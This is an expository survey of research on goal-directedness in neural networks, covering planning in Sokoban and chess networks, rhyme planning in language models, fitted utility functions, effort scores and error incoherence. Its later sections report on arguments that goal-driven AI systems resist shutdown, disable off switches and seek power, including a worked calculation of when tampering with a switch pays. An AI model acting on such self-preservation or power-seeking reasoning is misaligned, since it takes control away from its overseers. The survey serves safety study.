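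They then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of levels. In levels where the choice was between routes for a box, the box took the long route in 80.6%. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

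These experiments are strong evidence of a plan that guides behaviour. The evidence for search is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the network seemed to extend routes from both ends and abandon blocked ones. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already found a plan that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. It also reported that the player sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute. An observer who compared its moves with the shortest solution would count these extra moves as mistakes.

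*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the player will leave that square in a certain direction. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, whereas doing it to 37 chosen at random from the 59 cut it by 41.3%.

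The connections between the channels build a plan roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these routes a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

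The researchers tested the last step using a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the connections through which one route suppresses the other, both remained active. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a level on a 40 by 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

The network therefore has a plan and a search. It also has part of a world model, because its connections encode where a push will move a box. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimiser, and that the numbers in the channels work somewhat like estimates of how good each move is. These estimates do not match the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step, because they do not depend on a route's length. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers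 used this to make it choose the longer one.

The evidence for a represented goal is less clear. The network represents where the targets are, but that is information about the board. Its tendency to push boxes onto targets seems to lie in the connections that use those locations to build routes. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, the player took a different route but still put every box on a target, so the intervention changed the plan but not the goal. A small change to the network that made it push boxes somewhere else, without changing where it perceives the targets, would be better evidence of an explicit objective.

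### Looking ahead in chess

The first well-known evidence of this kind came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network alone chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, to exclude positions that simple rules of thumb can handle.

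The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board on which the original solution no longer worked well. They then ran the network on the original board while copying in one square's activations from the altered board. The square where the player's *second* move would land, after the opponent's reply, was important. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55. A probe could also read off the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

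Some of the network's attention heads, which carry information between squares, follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The network therefore has parts of a world model as well as a plan a few moves long. Jenner and colleagues claimed only that it looks ahead in some positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the player's fourth move, though the probe's accuracy was low that far ahead and the results varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it considers more than one possibility.

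Even a correct plan does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have played if its calculation had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the network had the solution at an intermediate layer but finally played a different move. It still seemed to look ahead normally in these puzzles, because the tests used by Jenner and colleagues gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When they pushed its activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

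The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, it rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move the network had chosen. The network can therefore assess progress towards winning, but without the external search its move does not depend on that assessment. The estimate is like the copy of the objective in the route table's file, which did not affect any journey.

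### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To end a line with a rhyme that makes sense, a model might improvise until the last word, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic investigated this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking its activations down into "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept.

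In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. The researchers also inserted features for a new final word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of them. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

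The planned word fits the criterion for an explicit objective, although it lasts for only one line. It represents how the line should end, the model uses it to choose the words before it, and changing it leads the model to write towards a different ending. Two candidate words were active at once, but this is not enough to show that the model searched through possible lines and scored them.

Hanna and Ameisen set two requirements for planning. A model must have a representation that causes it to produce a certain word later, and the same representation must make it choose a suitable context for that word. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to say "accountant", it must first write "an". The largest model they analysed internally, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), usually got this right, while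 the smallest always wrote "a". Removing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed. In couplets, however, even the larger models seldom adjusted the earlier words to fit a planned rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, report a clear case of probes and interventions giving different results. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations there with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line rhyme with the other poem up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they needed it, and did not use the copy at the line break.

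In Gemma, replacing the output of just five attention heads reproduced most of the effect. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar difference between two smaller models. Researchers could change the rhyme at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone therefore does not ensure that a model learns to plan ahead at the line break, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

### Goals in language models

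A planned rhyme is a very local goal. For safety it matters more whether a model that carries out a task represents the aim of the whole task. An early attempt to measure something like this from a network's activations was Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They proposed comparing two ways in which a policy might have arisen. One is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The other is to pick the policy itself at random. Their score is the ratio

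G = P(policy | optimised for a random reward) ÷ P(policy | chosen at random).

These probabilities are hard to calculate for a large system, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to predict how a policy had arisen. If both origins are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy was optimised, then G is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. They first tried this on 10,000 tiny environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy tended to stay where it was, since optimised policies did so less often.

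For language models, Xu and Rivera used training with infrequent feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness, because a policy for a reward that is available in only a few states has to look far ahead. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on only one random token in each text. A classifier trained on the models' activations learned to tell the two kinds apart. It also worked on models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models that received feedback on ten tokens per text between the two kinds.

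The classifier detected traces of how the models had been trained. This is useful, but it is not evidence of a world model, a plan or a goal, because the experiment did not show that infrequent feedback made a language model more goal-directed.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a model a definite goal and studied both its behaviour and its activations. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. It received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and had to choose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to mazes with a single route. They ran the model 10 times on each of 300 grids and compared every step with the best possible ones.

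The model's steps were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 66.6% of its steps in mazes were optimal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a fixed pattern such as moving towards the top right.

### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some of the grids. In the first version, the model had to fetch the key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it reached the goal every time. The second version had no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It took few non-optimal steps in these grids, but 75% of them brought it closer to the key. A third version had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, and the model collected the key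 in 67.3% of runs.

The researchers suggest that the goal in the prompt may compete with associations from training, since keys usually help in games. A model whose only objective was to reach the goal in as few steps as possible would have no reason to make a detour. The model may have a second, weaker objective of collecting keys, or only a habit of moving towards them. The 75% figure is hard to interpret by itself, because some mistakes would bring the model closer to the key by chance. The prompt also included an explanation of how keys and doors work and an instruction to pick up the key before opening a door, which may have caused part of the effect.

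### What the probes found before and after reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it chooses a step. Arghal and colleagues trained separate probes on its activations just before and just after this reasoning to predict what was on each square of the grid, how far away the goal was, and which steps the model would take.

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
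|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next step | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal | off by 3.2 steps | off by 2.7 steps |

The probe recovered an imprecise map. It usually marked several squares around the true positions of the model and the goal, and it often missed walls. But even on the largest grids, its best guess for either position was on average less than two steps away. After the reasoning, probes recovered less of the map but more about the next step. Longer plans were hard to recover at any time. The best probe, which used activations from before the reasoning, predicted the first five steps correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but this is a low standard because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction.

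The researchers also checked the model's mistakes against the map that the probe had decoded from it. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on this map. They took this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but some wrong steps will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Across all steps, about 87% were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attributed the lower figure to restricting the probe to a single position each for the model and the goal. The figure rose when they allowed several candidate positions, although that also makes more steps count as optimal.

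Their interventions were less successful. The researchers copied in activations from runs where the model or the goal was elsewhere on the grid, which should have changed the best step. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's choice in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once always did, but doing this at the tokens that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. The researchers concluded that the relevant information is probably spread over many layers.

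The study therefore shows that probes can read a rough world model and a short plan from the model's activations, but not that the model acts on those particular activations. It does show a represented goal of the kind held in text, since the prompt gives the goal's location and the model goes to a different square if the prompt puts the goal there. The activations also contain the goal's approximate position, but as with the targets in Sokoban, the model might represent this only as a fact about the grid. The experiments don't distinguish representing the goal's location from having the goal as an objective.

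### A large collection of shallow circuits?

The mixture of planning and odd habits in these studies fits an account of language models that one essayist proposed in March 2026. In 2019, the essayist would have expected systems this capable to pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control, but the models of early 2026 did not seem to behave that way. The essayist explains this by comparing a language model to a giant lookup table whose entries are small programs, or circuits, instead of answers. The circuits share the same neurons, so a model can hold an enormous number of them.

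Each circuit is shallow, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. Millidge had doubted for much the same reason that a powerful search could fit into a single pass through a network. The essayist thought that another shallow process selects which circuits to use. On hard problems, models often seemed to try one strategy after another and made little use of what they had learned from earlier failures. Even their misbehaviour looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

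If this is right, alignment might be easier than many people feared. Developers could find the harmful circuits and train them away one by one, and success would depend mostly on how much computing power they used. One reader objected that simple circuits can be combined to compute almost anything, as logic gates are in a computer. Circuits that are harmless individually could therefore still be harmful in combination, and training might make the combinations safe only in situations similar to those it covered.

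The most obvious difficulty for this account was reasoning in text, which lets a model continue a calculation over many passes. The essayist replied that each token holds only about 10 bits of information, so the process is like a queue of identical people who each hear what has been said so far, think for a second and add a word. Several readers answered that people also have a small short-term memory and rely on rules of thumb, yet can still plan. Simple mechanisms may produce thoughts that together achieve something none of the mechanisms could.

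Another reader pointed out that a model's memory includes both tokens and the activations it calculated at earlier positions in the text, which it can use through attention. If it makes a decision in an early layer at one token, later layers can use that decision at all the following tokens, even if the model hasn't written it down. This memory is limited because information can pass only from earlier layers to later ones, and a model has only around a hundred layers. In the rhyme experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B both stored information about the rhyme at the line break and used it several words later, without having written the rhyme in between.

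The essayist accepted that long chains of reasoning make things worse and might make the whole argument irrelevant. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to look for a search. The Sokoban network shows that training can build a search out of simple operations when the network can repeat them many times. A language model repeats its operations by writing, so a search may be spread over its text and its activations, and a probe at a single token could miss most of it.

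## Do language models act as if they had a single stable utility function?

A search spread over a model's text and activations may be hard to find, but researchers can still ask whether a single objective accounts for the model's behaviour. They have tested whether a model's stated choices agree with one another, whether it fully uses its abilities when a user gives it a goal, and whether its mistakes all point in the same direction. A model can have one of these properties without the others; for example, it might rank outcomes consistently when asked but make little effort to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

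### Fitting utilities to stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The outcomes included the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and global poverty falling by 10%. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, so the result for each pair was the percentage of times the model chose each outcome.

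They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these percentages. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, so the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time.

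Unlike the function fitted to the twitching robot, this one can fail. The researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the function contains only 1,000 numbers, and it has to predict choices between pairs the researchers left out of the fitting. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not guarantee it will succeed.

The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, which also had fewer circular preferences. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models below 1% did. When the options included gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, the larger models valued them closer to their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with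 the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results date from February 2025 and cover models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This is good evidence of an implicit objective, at least for answers to questions of this kind. The evidence of an explicit objective is much weaker and comes mainly from probes, which predicted the utilities from the larger models' activations almost as well as the fitted function did.

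The researchers also trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, the trained model chose the option with the highest utility under its new preferences 30.0% of the time, while the original model chose the option with the highest utility under its original preferences 36.6% of the time. The new preferences may have carried over to the open questions, or many of the answers might have fitted both sets of preferences, which already agreed on most pairs. The training adjusted the whole network, so it did not identify a component that represents what the model is trying to achieve.

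### Order, wording and context

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Some critics concluded that the experiment measured answering habits more than preferences. Mazeika and colleagues replied that when a model has to choose, always picking the same letter indicates indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted other choices much better. That supports their reading, though a preference too weak to overcome the habit would produce the same split.

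Indifference is a weaker explanation for preferences that change with the wording of a question. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives from one country a model would trade for one life from another, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reworded the question found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. One of Mazeika's co-authors later reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, the rate at which lives are valued equally.

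The researchers had tested other variations themselves, including seven languages, typing errors and different labels for the options, and the utilities stayed highly correlated. The two findings are compatible because a correlation over a varied list of outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a free kayak. It can stay high even when the ratio between two similar outcomes changes a lot.

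A model can also produce very different rankings on request. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A utility function therefore describes a model in a particular role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that deployment context alone can change how a model ranks countries.

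### Newer tests of consistency

In June 2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. For each model and subject area, it used between 136 and 168 outcomes and left 5% of the pairs out of the fitting. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices in those pairs.

A function can predict most choices on a fixed list and still fail when the options change slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this by making statements from the 2025 experiment more or less intense. If a model prefers rescuing ten people to some other outcome, and prefers rescuing a hundred people to rescuing ten, it should also prefer rescuing a hundred to the other outcome. The researchers built 100 "ladders" of statements that increased in intensity and compared them with 30 other statements. A coherent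 model should choose the statement on the ladder more often at each step up. Based on the results, the researchers doubted that the models' values were coherent.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the assumption of a single ranking more directly. Models chose, for example, the funnier of two jokes or which person to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. In every combination of model and dataset, circular choices were more common than a single ranking with random errors would produce (p < 0.01).

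This can happen when a model switches between rankings. Suppose it uses one of three at random for each choice: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The formula in "Utility Engineering" cannot reproduce this pattern. It gives x more than half of the choices over y only if μ(x) is higher than μ(y), so μ(A) would have to be higher than μ(B), μ(B) higher than μ(C), and μ(C) higher than μ(A), which is impossible. A model with several objectives that become active in different contexts, as in shard theory, would behave like this. But the researchers varied the prompt, sometimes telling the model that it was a professional comedian, so some of the rankings may come from the prompts.

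All these experiments asked models what they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead studied which real tasks models choose. It describes another 2026 study of such choices that found only moderate coherence, and reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences but found no reliable effect. If a fitted utility function does not predict how hard a model works, it may describe little beyond the model's answers.

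### Using abilities in full

Effort is difficult to measure because a poor result may come from a lack of ability, a problem that Arghal and colleagues also point out. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with it by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources for a given goal. They score it as

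GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

They tested this with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

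- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build those two towers, although each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
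- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights, so that the model has to measure the blocks first.

The researchers tested what a model could do by giving it each part of a task separately. For information gathering, they asked it only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

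Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the tallest possible tower is 18 cm. If the simulation predicts an average of 17.8 cm and the model's towers average 16.9 cm, then GD = (16.9 − 16) ÷ (17.8 − 16) = 0.5.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each model 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most scored below 1, which represents full goal-directedness, on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only when they had to measure the blocks themselves. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which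 towers to build, so their scores on that task were lower.

The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. A model that measured each block once would judge a 9 cm block taller than a 10 cm one about 23% of the time, compared with about 1% if it measured each block nine times.

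Longer prompts did not explain most of the shortfall. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

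The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the separate parts. If it makes less than a full effort there too, the researchers underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also could not test reasoning models systematically, because these models often made up the environment's replies.

A low score shows that a model's behaviour serves something besides building the best tower. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may also have taught models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the user's goal without full effort, or it may be fully pursuing a mixture of that goal and brevity. A high score would not show that a model has an objective of its own in its weights, because the user supplies the goal in the prompt and the model could use its abilities in full through well-learned routines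 for measuring and stacking.

### The hot mess conjecture

A model will make mistakes even at full effort, and these may show whether it is consistently pursuing a different goal. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) conjectures that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently. For example, people are the most intelligent animals, yet they often undermine their own plans.

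As a first test, Sohl-Dickstein asked four volunteers to list 60 entities across four categories: machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions explained partly as how well an entity's behaviour could be described as optimising a single fixed utility function. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

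Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study of subjective judgements. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have seen less purpose in behaviour they did not understand. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because it does many more things that puzzle people. A system can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. If its raw abilities triple while the share it uses coherently halves, it achieves one and a half times as much.

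### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgements with measurements. They gave a model the same task about 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average response and the correct one, while variance is how much its responses differ from one another. A model that always makes the same mistake has only bias. The researchers measure incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance (variance ÷ error).

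Suppose a question has four possible answers and A is correct. We can represent A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. If the model answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, its average response is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Bias² is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, which is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The squared distance from the average is 0.72 for A and 0.32 for B, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48.

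| Responses | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 40% |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The second and third models are right equally often, but the second tends to give the same wrong answer when it errs. The last model is by far the most reliable but also has the highest incoherence, because its few errors depart from its usual answer. The main results use a related formula based on logarithms of probabilities, and Hägele and colleagues report that both formulas show the same patterns.

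### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety. In all of these, incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also split the responses to each question into those longer than the median and those shorter. The two groups were about equally accurate, but incoherence was much higher in the longer group.

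This does not mean that extra reasoning causes inconsistency. Incoherence fell slightly with a larger reasoning budget for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer may instead mean that the model has lost track of the task. Averaging several answers to each question also helped. With E answers, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original size, or about a quarter for four answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent deleting a file.

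The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Hägele and colleagues describe the effect of reasoning length as their most robust finding and the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

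They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser by predicting each step it took towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, they ended up closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

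### What counts as incoherent

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It rates a broken model that gives the same answer to every question as perfectly coherent, and a nearly perfect system as highly incoherent if its tiny remaining errors are random, even though such errors are no reason to expect the system to pursue goals badly. The critic also argues that the small networks in the imitation experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, which is no evidence about which goals a capable system would pursue.

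In reply, one of the researchers accepted some of this and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The researcher also acknowledged that the team had not studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single run. This matters a great deal for agents, because if a model relentlessly pursued a different wrong goal in each of 30 runs, its errors would be very incoherent by this measure even though it was pursuing a goal in every run.

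The split also does not show whether a system has an explicit objective. A route table with one wrong entry produces the same error on every journey, so all its error is bias, but it has no objective about driving times. A program that searches for the fastest route using unreliable traffic reports may choose a different wrong road each day, so most of its error may be variance even though its explicit objective never changes.

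In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected. This is evidence against a strong, stable preference about disconnection, at least as expressed in its answers to that question. For most of their other tasks, the researchers had a correct answer for comparison, and they believed that training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, this will add a consistent bias. As models improve, variance and failures to learn the training objective may both shrink towards zero, and most of the remaining error would then come from developers rewarding the wrong thing.

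## Which dangers depend on an explicit objective?

Many arguments about dangerous AI concern instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help it achieve something else. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-driven systems will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their utility functions unchanged and acquire resources. His opening example, which *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes at length, is a chess-playing robot. "Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off," Omohundro wrote, and it will also try to break into other machines and copy itself, although nobody programmed it to do either.

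A conventional chess program has an explicit objective and a search, yet it does none of this. Its model of the world contains a board and the rules for moving the pieces but no off switch, so it cannot consider a plan that involves one. To resist being switched off, Omohundro's robot would need a model of the room around it, actions that affect the switch, and an objective that extends past the moment when someone might press it. If its objective covered only its next move, being switched off afterwards would not affect how well it met that objective.

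A system can also resist interference without working out why it should. If robots earned more reward in training when they avoided people who switched them off, they could learn a habit of avoiding those people. The habit might fail against a kind of switch that was absent from training, whereas a planner with a good enough world model could deal with the new switch the first time it encountered one.

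Clark points out that an early shutdown makes success less likely for any goal that takes time, because the system won't be there to finish. This doesn't mean the system will resist. Suppose a robot would finish its job with probability 0.9 if nobody interfered, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so disabling the switch could add up to 0.09. But if tampering carries a 20% risk that someone notices and stops the robot for good, its chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it does better to leave the switch alone. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow is not going to spend years trying to become one.

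Clark also names two kinds of system that the argument does not apply to. One is uncertain about its own objective, and so may value people's ability to correct it. The other has incomplete preferences, like those in Thornley's example of the apple and the book. Thornley has proposed building systems of this second kind so that they will accept being shut down.

### One end state or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of Omohundro's informal argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate it, suppose a system can go left or right. Going left leads to one end state, A, while going right leads to a further choice between three, B, C and D. The system takes the path to whichever end state has the highest utility. An observer who knows nothing about its utilities might treat them as four independent draws from the same distribution. Each end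 state is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies to the right with probability 3/4.

The result does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Any four different utilities, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. In 6 of these, A gets the 10 and the system goes left. In the other 18, it goes right. Each assignment that sends the system left can be turned into one that sends it right by swapping A's utility with that of B, C or D. If A is the state of being switched off, the system stays on under most assignments.

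Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Roughly, they measure it by drawing many random utility functions and averaging the best result the system could get under each one. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a system that has gone left can get 1/2 on average, because it has a single draw, while one that has gone right can get 3/4, because it can take the highest of three draws.

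Their general theorem covers routes through many states and systems that value the near future more than the distant one. If the region to the right contains a copy of everything available on the left, going right is optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards as going left. They also considered systems that maximise their long-run average reward, and showed that these tend not to end up in any particular state. A switched-off system can only stay off, so such systems tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

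The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the system can observe completely. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that such policies would tend to gather resources at the expense of anyone else in the environment. They said they did not yet understand formally when seeking power means taking it from others.

### Dropping the requirement of optimality

Real systems are seldom optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a condition close to Flint's retargetability. Their simplified Pac-Man has three endings: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. The ghost is the best ending in two of them, so a utility maximiser survives in the other four. A system that picks an ending at random also tends to survive,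 as does one with a dial numbered 1 to 6 that runs into the ghost only when the dial is set to 1. For both the maximiser and the dial system, the settings that lead to death can be permuted into settings that lead to survival, and more settings lead to survival than to death. The theorem does not cover a rule that always chooses the ghost, because changing its settings cannot redirect it.

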